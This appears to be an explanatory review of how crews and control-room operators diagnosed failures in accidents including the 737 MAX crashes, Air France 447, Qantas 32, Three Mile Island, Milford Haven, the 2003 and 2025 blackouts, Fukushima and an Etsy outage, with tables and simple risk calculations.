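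Mechanics had replaced the left sensor shortly before the first flight, but the new one's readings were off by about 21 degrees. According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, the captain handed over control before comparing the instruments, so the crew probably knew about the replacement and the earlier faults.

After several MCAS activations, these pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain flipped the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched them off again. This simple experiment isolated the faulty function, even though he had never heard of MCAS. The crew ran the checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker active throughout.

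After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and the warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The next crew therefore did not learn of the most dangerous symptom or the action that had stopped it.

On flight 610 the next morning, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. Within 40 seconds, the first officer told the captain that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully retracted. The pilots then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS, although they had no way of knowing that.

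The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. Ten seconds after he began reading, the flaps were fully retracted again and MCAS resumed. It activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time while the first officer worked through the checklist, which did not cover the stabiliser. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the crew had a flight control problem, gave them eight heading instructions in about five minutes.

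The captain then gave the first officer control, apparently without explaining how much trimming he had been doing. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for only about 10. He was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force shortly before the aircraft hit the sea.

The captain's trimming kept the aircraft flyable, but it may also have made the problem look less urgent. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, and the captain seems to have done the same here.

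The Ethiopian pilots had more information because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued a directive on 7 November 2018. In it, the FAA described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew flipped the switches. Flipping them stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, the easiest way to raise the nose.

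With the electric trim switched off, the crew could trim only by turning the wheel by hand, which gets harder as speed increases because the air pushes more strongly on the tail. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, so the crew had probably turned the switches back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. The crew had chosen the right switches but needed to trim the aircraft before turning them off.

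The crew of the first flight probably knew about the earlier faults and had a third pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to separate the effect of these advantages from that of skill, so the first flight doesn't show that a good crew could have saved the other two.

### A simulator test without the alerts

Before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop.

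Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this. The test therefore left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts, as did Boeing's written safety assessment of the stabiliser trim. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing also did not examine repeated activations.

Boeing also assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It assumed they would promptly trim away any extra force and follow the memorised procedure. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, but on the accident flights the trim stopped whenever a pilot pressed the trim switches and started again later.

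Boeing allowed three seconds for the crew to respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On both accident flights, the captain began trimming against MCAS about 11 or 12 seconds after it first activated. The captains may have responded sooner by pulling back on the column, but neither crew started the runaway stabiliser procedure at that point.

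Because of these assumptions, Boeing rated mistaken MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under common certification targets, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion.

Suppose an airline fleet has 350 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day. That is about a million hours a year:

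350 × 8 × 365 = 1,022,000

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours would then happen about ten times a year. If crews mishandled one case in ten, there would be about one crash a year. The lower rating was therefore safe only if crews almost always responded correctly, which the simulator test was supposed to establish. The Los Angeles Times notes that a higher rating would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed the design problems.

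The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. This is a fair criticism of Boeing's test, but it doesn't show how much the alerts delayed the accident crews. Their ignorance of MCAS and its on-and-off behaviour could also explain much of the delay. Measuring the alerts' effect would require running the same MCAS failure with and without them, much as the Halden researchers compared base and complex scenarios.

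### The seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The Indonesian investigators' final report repeated all seven and added 25 of its own, as Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, lists all seven.

| What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
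| Make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts, and change the design, procedures or training where needed | New software, checklists and training, and a revised safety assessment |
| Require the same for all other US-certified airliners | New criteria for safety assessments in 2024, but no clear sign of a review of existing aircraft |
| Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own aircraft | Joint work with Brazil, Canada and Europe on MAX training; unclear for other aircraft |
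| Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses | Voluntary industry methods |
| Write those methods into FAA rules and guidance | No specific guidance on an FAA list from September 2025 |
| Develop design standards for tools that show pilots which failure matters most | A general legal requirement for new aircraft types |
| Require such tools on airliners | The same law, which does not cover existing aircraft |

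The first recommendation had the clearest results. FAA (2022) describes the checks the agency made before the MAX returned to service. Boeing added disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors to its pilots' handbook as a sign of unreliable airspeed. Pilots also had to practise handling a false high reading on take-off and, separately, a runaway stabiliser in a simulator.

The FAA at first provisionally concluded that pilots needed only ground training, not this simulator training. Its initial evaluation of the revised software had compared the MAX with the older 737 in stalls, upsets and wind shear, with MCAS either working or failed. None of the scenarios it lists included a false angle-of-attack reading and the alerts that come with it. The FAA changed its conclusion after further software modifications and a new evaluation with the other regulators in 2020.

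The FAA also considered letting pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. In its tests, pilots could not easily reach the breaker with their harnesses fastened, and one had to leave his seat and search for a long time. In another case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the stick shaker but caused other problems that the crew did not detect. Canada's regulator allowed the procedure, but the FAA rejected it, so a false warning can still distract a US crew for the rest of a flight.

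Progress is harder to establish for aircraft in general. *FAA's N 8110.120*, a notice to certification staff, refers to an August 2024 rule that standardised the criteria for safety assessments. The notice also describes a legal requirement to check at several stages whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Such a check could have helped with MCAS, which Boeing extended to lower speeds in 2016 without changing its hazard rating.

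AviationPros' *FAA Response to 737 MAX Crash Report Preserves Boeing's Big Role* reports that the FAA promised to examine assumptions about how pilots respond in emergencies. But the FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of its guidance updated in September 2025, includes no title on how to test those assumptions. The list may be out of date, since it still includes a 1988 safety assessment guide that the NTSB had criticised.

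Manufacturers have done some of this work themselves through their trade association, GAMA. In *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), GAMA asks designers to identify possible crew errors and rate how severe each would be before and after safeguards. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers choosing pilots who represent those who will fly the aircraft, which is useful because a company's test pilots may respond faster than an average airline crew. However, the error analysis is explicitly optional and relies on designers thinking of the right errors.

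The last two recommendations concern diagnosis. A 2020 US law requires new airliner types to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise their actions, but Congress exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX in 2022. A diagnostic tool would need to compare the sensors and show pilots when the readings disagree, so that it doesn't rely on the same false reading as the alerts.

### Air France 447

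The NTSB saw a similar problem in the accident of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris and cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so two first officers were in the cockpit. They noticed that they had lost the speed readings. The standard response was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings could be trusted again. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled.

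The aircraft automatically sent 24 maintenance messages to the airline during the emergency. The pilots' display showed a series of failure messages, but none for unreliable airspeed. The French investigators, the BEA, concluded that the displayed messages did not help the crew to diagnose the blocked probes quickly or identify the right procedure.

The readings were wrong for only about a minute. By then the crew's response had created a second problem, a stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

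The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed was very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. This was a masked failure in which the alarm also discouraged the correct action, lowering the nose.

The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA recommended that Europe's regulator study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such situations. The NTSB reports that the BEA rated the regulator's response "partially adequate".

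A better list of messages might have helped the pilots at the start, but they could have stayed safe by holding the nose angle and power, even without identifying the ice. For failures that leave little time, a simple action that works for several causes is probably more useful than a fast diagnosis.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. The aircraft, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, was at about 7,000 feet. Engine fragments cut through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic, electrical, braking and flight control systems.

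The pilots heard two bangs, so they knew almost immediately that the trouble was in the engine. Their display then filled with dozens of messages about the damaged systems, each with its own actions to complete. The captain kept the aircraft flying on autopilot near Singapore while the first officer worked through the messages, which took about 50 minutes.

Five pilots were in the cockpit. The normal crew was a captain, a first officer and a second officer. A captain training as an examiner was assessing the flight, and another captain was supervising him. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing, and the two extra captains helped work out whether the aircraft could stop on the runway.

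The crew did not follow every instruction on the display. They did not move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they did not know whether the damaged pipes would hold. Their landing program gave no usable answer until they changed the runway condition from wet to dry. They then found that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. It landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst, and nobody was hurt.

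### Why Qantas 32 ended well

| | Lion Air 610 | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first sign to end of flight | 11 minutes | Under 4.5 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Pilots | 2 | 3, one resting at first | 5 |
| Height at the start | Taking off | 35,000 feet | 7,000 feet |
| Obvious source of trouble | No | No | Yes |
| Reliable speed readings | Only on the right side | Not in the first minute | Yes |

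The time available clearly mattered, because the Qantas crew dealt with roughly one message a minute, and at that pace the Air France crew could have handled about four before hitting the sea. But the time available also depends on what pilots do, and the Air France pilots would have had hours if they had held the nose angle steady.

Altitude explains less of the difference in outcome between Air France 447 and Qantas 32. Air France 447 was much higher when its emergency began, but height gives a crew time only while the aircraft is under control.

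The extra pilots took on work that would have overloaded two people, and they could check each other's calculations. A third pilot may also have helped on the first Lion Air flight. The Air France captain arrived after the critical mistake and had to interpret the instruments without having seen the situation develop. Extra people are most useful if they are present from the start, or if someone can quickly explain to them what has happened.

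The Qantas crew's largest advantage may have been that they knew what had started the failures. Their aircraft had much more physical damage than those of the 737 MAX and Air France crews, but they could trust their basic instruments, and most of their work was finding out which systems still functioned. The other crews had to discover which readings were false. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how hard an emergency is.

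These explanations are plausible, but the accidents cannot show how much each factor contributed, because Qantas 32 had more pilots, more time, better instruments and a clearer cause at the same time. Etherington and colleagues compared single pilots with two-pilot crews facing the same failures in a simulator, but their groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

### What accident reports leave out

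Investigators also disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. In a press release, the NTSB (2019) stressed that its recommendations did not include an analysis of the MAX pilots' actions. But when Ethiopia published its final report, the NTSB complained that the report did not cover human performance enough. The BEA agreed and asked for changes, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023).

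On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, hit birds while approaching Muan in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up and ran into an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, so they did not capture the alerts or the pilots' discussions during the part of the flight most relevant here.

Successes are also easy to overlook. The first Lion Air flight is famous only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Investigators examine some flights that end safely, but mainly when there is serious damage. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) includes one such case, the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a panel from its side in January 2024 and landed with eight minor injuries among 177 people.

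Calculating a true success rate would require counting every similar failure, including those that crews resolved without much trouble. For the MAX, one of the three known flights with a false sensor reading and repeated MCAS activations landed safely. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for that success rate runs from 1 to 91 percent, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how other crews would have done.

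The record for blocked airspeed probes is better. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising, and all of them landed safely. These flights show that crews usually survived the failure, although 13 cases are too few to rule out a crash risk as high as 25 percent.

The BEA found little sign that these crews had carried out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. Most of them probably made only small changes to a stable aircraft and waited for the readings to return. Their safe landings are good evidence that the aircraft was forgiving, but much weaker evidence that the crews had diagnosed the fault.

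## Accidents in nuclear, process and power-grid control rooms

Control room operators often have more time than pilots to work out what is wrong and more colleagues to ask, but this helps less when everyone is relying on the same misleading control panel. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators took more than two hours to close off a leaking valve.

### Three Mile Island

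At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, one of the plant's reactors lost the water supply to its steam generators and shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's water loop rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the loop began to lose water.

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Suppose such a valve sticks open once in 50 times. The light looks the same whether or not the valve sticks, so an operator who sees it should still put the chance of a stuck valve at 1 in 50. If the light depended on a sensor that detected the valve's actual position and was wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of a stuck valve behind a "closed" light would be:

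(0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002

That is about 1 in 5,000. The operators took the light to be the second kind, much as all seven Halden crews with a false valve indicator did decades later.

The crew also had to deal with an unrelated fault. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the backup feedwater pumps were running, but he missed two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the water. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew opened the valves after eight minutes, which fixed this fault, but the reactor was still leaking.

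The most damaging mistake came from how the operators judged the amount of water in the reactor. They had no gauge for the reactor's water level, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop with a cushion of steam at the top. The stuck valve was also at the top of this tank. As steam escaped through it, water surged into the tank, so the pressurizer level rose while the reactor was losing water and the pressure was falling.

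In *A Little Background*, a blog post that draws on the official investigations, Devanney explains why this combination was so confusing. Instructors had taught operators that pressure and level move in the same direction, and their simulator always behaved that way. The instructors had also drilled them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the steam cushion would disappear. The simulator stopped if a trainee let this happen.

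The level was high and rising, so the operators concluded that the loop held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. About half of the reactor's core eventually melted. The operators' reasoning resembled that in the third CES run, where one missing piece of knowledge was enough to produce a wrong diagnosis.

Other signs did point to an open valve. BTW Media lists a hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling pressure. But the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators had another explanation for the hot pipe. Alarms were also a poor guide, because some were always on. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

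A crew at another plant had already made much the same mistake. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in Ohio on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open after a loss of feedwater. His *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes the start of this event as almost identical to the start of the Three Mile Island accident. His crew found the leak after about 20 minutes, and their reactor was producing much less heat because it was only starting up. No clear warning about the event reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Similarly, the Lion Air crew that survived the sensor fault left the symptom and the action that mattered most to the next crew out of its report.

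Two crews with similar training misinterpreted the same readings, so the error at Three Mile Island was probably not due mainly to the individual operators. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, partly because their training had been so deficient.

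### Milford Haven

Valve indicators also misled the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A severe electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and a lightning strike started a fire that shut down another. During the disturbance, operators kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

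The outlet valve of one vessel in this unit was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then flowed through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. These pipes were not designed for so much liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

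In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms:

275 / 11 = 25 alarms a minute

60 / 25 = 2.4 seconds per alarm

This is 25 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. If each alarm took 26 seconds to handle, as it did for the busiest operators in Buddaraju's experiment, two people could deal with about 51 of the 275, and doing so would leave them no time to think about the plant.

The operators could have found the full vessel by comparing the liquid going in with the liquid coming out, without relying on the valve indicator. But HSE found that the control screens gave no overview of the process. A blocked outlet raises the level in one vessel and lowers it in the next, which can look like two local problems when the vessels appear on separate screens. An operator can respond sensibly to each one without noticing that liquid is accumulating between them.

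Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion at Milford Haven, although the accident is best known for its alarms. Having fewer alarms gave no clear help in the ethylene plant experiment, where the screen showed a valve's position wrongly, as it had at Milford Haven. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed and the decision to keep the unit running as factors in the explosion. Shutting the unit down would have stopped the vessel from filling, even if nobody had found the closed valve.

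### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working, but nothing on the operators' screens showed that it had failed.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force begins its account of the blackout at 12:15, when bad input data disabled a monitoring tool at MISO, the organisation that oversaw the regional grid. At 13:31 one of FirstEnergy's generators shut down, and shortly after 14:14 the company's alarm system failed. Beginning at 15:05, three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees. The operators did not know about these failures and "took no action", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Soon after 16:00, the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada, leaving 50 million people without power.

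The MISO tool could have warned of the same problems, but it had failed for a different reason, so two layers of monitoring were already down when the region lost the three lines.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American electricity industry's reliability body, criticises the operators for not noticing the silence. They received no new alarms after 14:14, but more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the software. Suppose they normally saw a routine alarm every two minutes on average. If alarms arrive independently, the chance of seeing none for *t* minutes is:

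P(no alarms) = e^(−t/2)

The chance of no alarms is about 0.7 percent over 10 minutes and about 1 in 22,000 over 20 minutes. Real alarms come in bursts, so the true chances are higher. Even so, the silence would have been good evidence of a fault by 14:34, when the first of the three lines to fail was still working.

Understandably, nobody made this inference. Operators look for alarms, and when there are none they can usually get on with something else. The operators had another clue in calls from neighbouring operators about trouble on the lines, but they trusted their screens. Students in Skitka's experiment showed the same kind of automation bias when their aid gave no alert.

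Alarm reduction could make such a failure harder to notice. If a plant meets the common goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes, an operator would have to wait at least 100 minutes for a silence as informative as 20 minutes of silence here. A better solution is for the alarm system to send a regular test signal and a separate program to alert the operators if the signal stops.

With working alarms, the operators would have had about an hour to respond after the first line failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final investigation found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. Even operators who understood the situation would have found that decision hard, because it meant cutting off their own customers to prevent a blackout that had not yet happened.

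### Fukushima Daiichi

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a single cause disabled both the cooling equipment and the instruments at several reactors. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, an earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami then flooded many of the power panels and stopped the generators at every unit except Unit 6. Units 1 to 3 also lost the direct current that supplied their instruments and controls, and their remaining cooling systems stopped one after another. TEPCO owned the plant and had an interest in stressing the size of the tsunami, but the loss of power is not in dispute.

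The control room for Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima Dai-ichi had enough people. According to TEPCO, 24 operators were there when the earthquake struck. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government's investigation, adds that off-duty colleagues came in to help. But unlike the extra pilots on Qantas 32, the extra operators at Fukushima faced panels that had gone dark. They could inspect equipment in person, but only by going through damaged buildings and, later, rising radiation.

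The missing information also made it hard to decide which reactor needed help first. Unit 1 had a cooling system that could run without pumps, but its valves were designed to close if their control power failed. The operators could not see whether the valves had closed. That evening, site managers believed the system was working and worried more about Unit 2, but Unit 1 was the first to melt.

Workers connected batteries to some of the instruments, and at 21:19 Unit 1's gauge showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later calculations indicate that the fuel had been uncovered for hours. The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a column of water beside it. Heat had probably boiled away some of this column, which made the gauge read too high.

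The batteries had restored power to the gauge without making it accurate. In one respect, the false reading was more dangerous than no reading, because it gave the crew reason to think they still had time. Their best protection was to check it against other evidence, such as radiation levels, but those measurements were also scarce.

### Eighty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left operators almost no time to act. It was the first European blackout caused by a cascade of excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026, and *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), presents the panel's main findings.

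Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering useful energy. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid. Lightly loaded power lines supply reactive power and raise the voltage.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. With a ratio of 0.2, for example, plants that cut their output by 500 megawatts also absorb 100 fewer megavars (the unit of reactive power), so the voltage rises. If it rises far enough, generators disconnect to prevent damage and stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage further.

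Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describe this timeline in detail.

| Time | What happened | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Previous evening to morning | A generator in Andalusia became unavailable. The grid operator replaced it overnight but not for the rest of the day. | Scheduling another generator |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillated twice. Operators connected lines and reduced exports. | Manual action, which stopped the oscillations |
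| 12:22 to 12:32 | The grid seemed calm, with voltages below 420 kilovolts. | Reconnecting shunt reactors by hand |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage rose quickly. | Mainly automatic voltage control |
| 12:32:57 to 12:33:19 | Generators disconnected in a cascade. | Only automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:24 | The two countries lost step with the rest of Europe, and the last links failed. | Nothing known |

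The grid had fully collapsed 84 seconds after the voltage began its fast rise. The cascade lasted 22 seconds before the grid lost synchronism with its neighbours. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the oscillations had made the voltage too low. ENTSO-E concludes that operators could not have connected the rest by hand in time.

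Operators probably had their last real chance to intervene in the ten minutes before 12:32, but they had little reason to act. The oscillations had stopped and the voltage was within limits. Reconnecting the shunt reactors could have made the voltage too low again if the oscillations returned. The measures that stopped the oscillations were sensible, but they had also raised the voltage and so contributed to the next problem.

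The operators' information was also incomplete. According to pv magazine, they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were providing. Voltage on the main network could also look normal while it was too high elsewhere. Gouverneur reports that when the first transformer disconnected near Granada, the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kilovolts.

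The planners had much more time. The Electric Power Research Institute notes that the number of units scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had checked that morning whether it needed to replace the missing generator and decided that it didn't. That decision looks like a mistake in hindsight, but some of the running generators also absorbed less reactive power than expected, which the planners could not fully control.

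Red Eléctrica (2025) attributes more of the failure to those generators, arguing that static equipment such as shunt reactors can't replace the dynamic voltage control that generators were supposed to provide. This is technically fair, because a shunt reactor switches on or off while a generator can adjust continuously. But it doesn't explain why so much shunt capacity had to depend on manual switching. The panel found in simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

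Automatic protection was fast enough, but much of it operated incorrectly. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Spain's rules also left a margin of only 0 to 5 kilovolts, because they allowed the grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times but required some generators to stay connected only up to 435 and others up to 440. A grid limit of 420, as in most of Europe, would have left 15 to 20 kilovolts.

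Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation is short, worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, whereas this emergency began with high voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage, because it reduces the load on the lines. Automation in such an emergency must therefore act quickly, but its designers must also have anticipated the type of failure.

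### Different failures of information

| Accident | What the operators saw | Time available | What could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A false sign that a valve had closed | Over an hour before serious core damage | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe |
| Milford Haven | A false valve position and a flood of alarms | About five hours | Flow in compared with flow out |
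| Ohio, 2003 | No alarms | About an hour after the first line failed | The silence, phone calls |
| Fukushima Unit 1 | Dark panels, then a false water level | A few hours at most | Radiation, inspection of the cooling system |
| Spain, 2025 | Normal voltages, then a very fast rise | Under 90 seconds | A display of reactive power reserves |

Spain was the only case in which time was clearly the main obstacle during the emergency itself. At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, the operators had time but believed a false indicator, and more time would have helped only if it had led them to question that indicator. Most of the useful clues in the last column came from sources other than the failed display. For example, an operator who doubts a valve light can learn more from the pressure or flow beyond the valve than from looking at the light again.

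A remedy for one of these problems can do little for another. Filtering alarms would have given the refinery operators more time to think, but it would not have helped the Ohio operators, whose screens were already empty. Backup batteries could have kept the panels lit at Fukushima but could not have corrected the water gauge. Even faster operators with better displays probably could not have saved the Spanish grid after 12:32:57.

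### Changes in design and rules

After Three Mile Island, US regulators required reactors to show the actual position of relief valves. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that crews could protect the core before they knew what had failed. The procedures at Halden took this approach, and the two false level gauges there exposed its main weakness, which is that it depends on accurate instruments. After Fukushima, regulators in the US and elsewhere required plants to have portable pumps and power supplies that could survive an extreme event.

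The Milford Haven accident led to new guidance on alarms. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, HSE asks designers to give every alarm a defined response and to leave operators enough time to carry it out. An alarm every 2.4 seconds does not leave enough time. HSE supports this guidance with evidence about the role of alarms in major accidents, but does not cite a measured reduction in accidents since.

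The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) made 46 recommendations after investigating the 2003 blackout. In its letter to the US president and the Canadian prime minister, it gave top priority to mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties for breaking them. In 2005, the US Congress passed a law to create such rules.

The panel's recommendations after the Iberian blackout are voluntary, though Red Eléctrica says many are already in place or under way. Power Magazine reports that the panel told grid operators to control shunt reactors automatically, while Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports only a call to analyse the options in detail.

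Accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure whether such reforms prevent them. Suppose a region has one major blackout every 20 years on average, and a reform halves the rate. The chance of going 20 years without one would rise from 37 to 61 percent. Twenty years without a major blackout would therefore be only weak evidence that the reform had worked.

Smaller events are common enough to count, so the fall in common-cause failures at US nuclear plants is measurable. That fall concerns equipment rather than how well crews diagnose faults. Regulators can also count alarms, but better alarm figures don't necessarily mean faster diagnosis.

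Official accident statistics can also omit warning signs. According to a section of the Iberian report reproduced in a blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, so it did not count the overvoltage that brought down the grid. The panel has asked grid companies to investigate unexpected generator disconnections during normal operation too. These happen often enough to reveal faulty protection settings before the next emergency and to show whether repairs have worked.

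## Field studies of teams responding to computing outages

Large computing services fail often enough that researchers can study emergencies without waiting years for one. D'Antonio and Xie (2025) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* that a team of eight engineers at Amazon received 232 support tickets in 17 weeks, or about two a day, although one fault could open several tickets. The programs behind such services depend on each other, so faults spread. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), a blog post on studying outages, adds that nobody understands the whole system and that a partial failure can quickly get better or worse while engineers work on it.

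Responders also leave unusually good records because they do much of their talking in text chat. The logs show what people suspected before anyone knew the answer, which reduces hindsight bias. Reports written for the public are less useful because companies seem to describe what they did much more often than the tradeoffs they considered. Slides published by USENIX (2024) describe a database of more than 10,000 public incident reports from nearly 600 organisations. A keyword search found "revert" 70 times and "disable" 101 times, but "tradeoff" and "sacrifice" only twice each.

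### An hour at Etsy

In the master's thesis *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) reconstructed how engineers resolved an outage at an online marketplace. *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis, identifies the marketplace as Etsy and reports that eight engineers took part. Allspaw combined their chat messages with interviews and with logs of alerts, code changes and the graphs they had looked at.

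Shortly after 1 p.m. on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, Etsy's personalised home page fell back to a generic list of popular items. Twelve minutes after the first reports, engineers noticed that a request for the page's sidebar had become very slow. They first suspected the part that displayed featured shops, then the part that displayed posts from the company's blog. One post linked to a shop that had closed. Etsy's software normally kept a copy of each result to avoid repeating work, but it didn't keep the error for the missing shop, so every page view sent a new request. The team took down the post and had the sidebar working again by 2:15.

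The engineers discussed five explanations and looked for evidence after proposing each one. Allspaw identified three rules of thumb in their diagnosis:

- Look first for a recent change to the software.
- If no change fits, widen the search to anything that might contribute.
- Choose the explanation that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms match a recent failure or a memorable one.

A fourth rule, for repairs, was to rely on a colleague's review of a change more than on automated tests. Twice, the engineers released changes before the tests had finished.

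The first rule didn't lead the engineers to this fault, because the trigger was a closed shop, not new software. The third rule resembles Klein's account of fire commanders and carries the same risk when a new problem looks like an old one. The thesis covers one outage and one team, so it is good evidence that engineers use these rules but not of how often the rules work.

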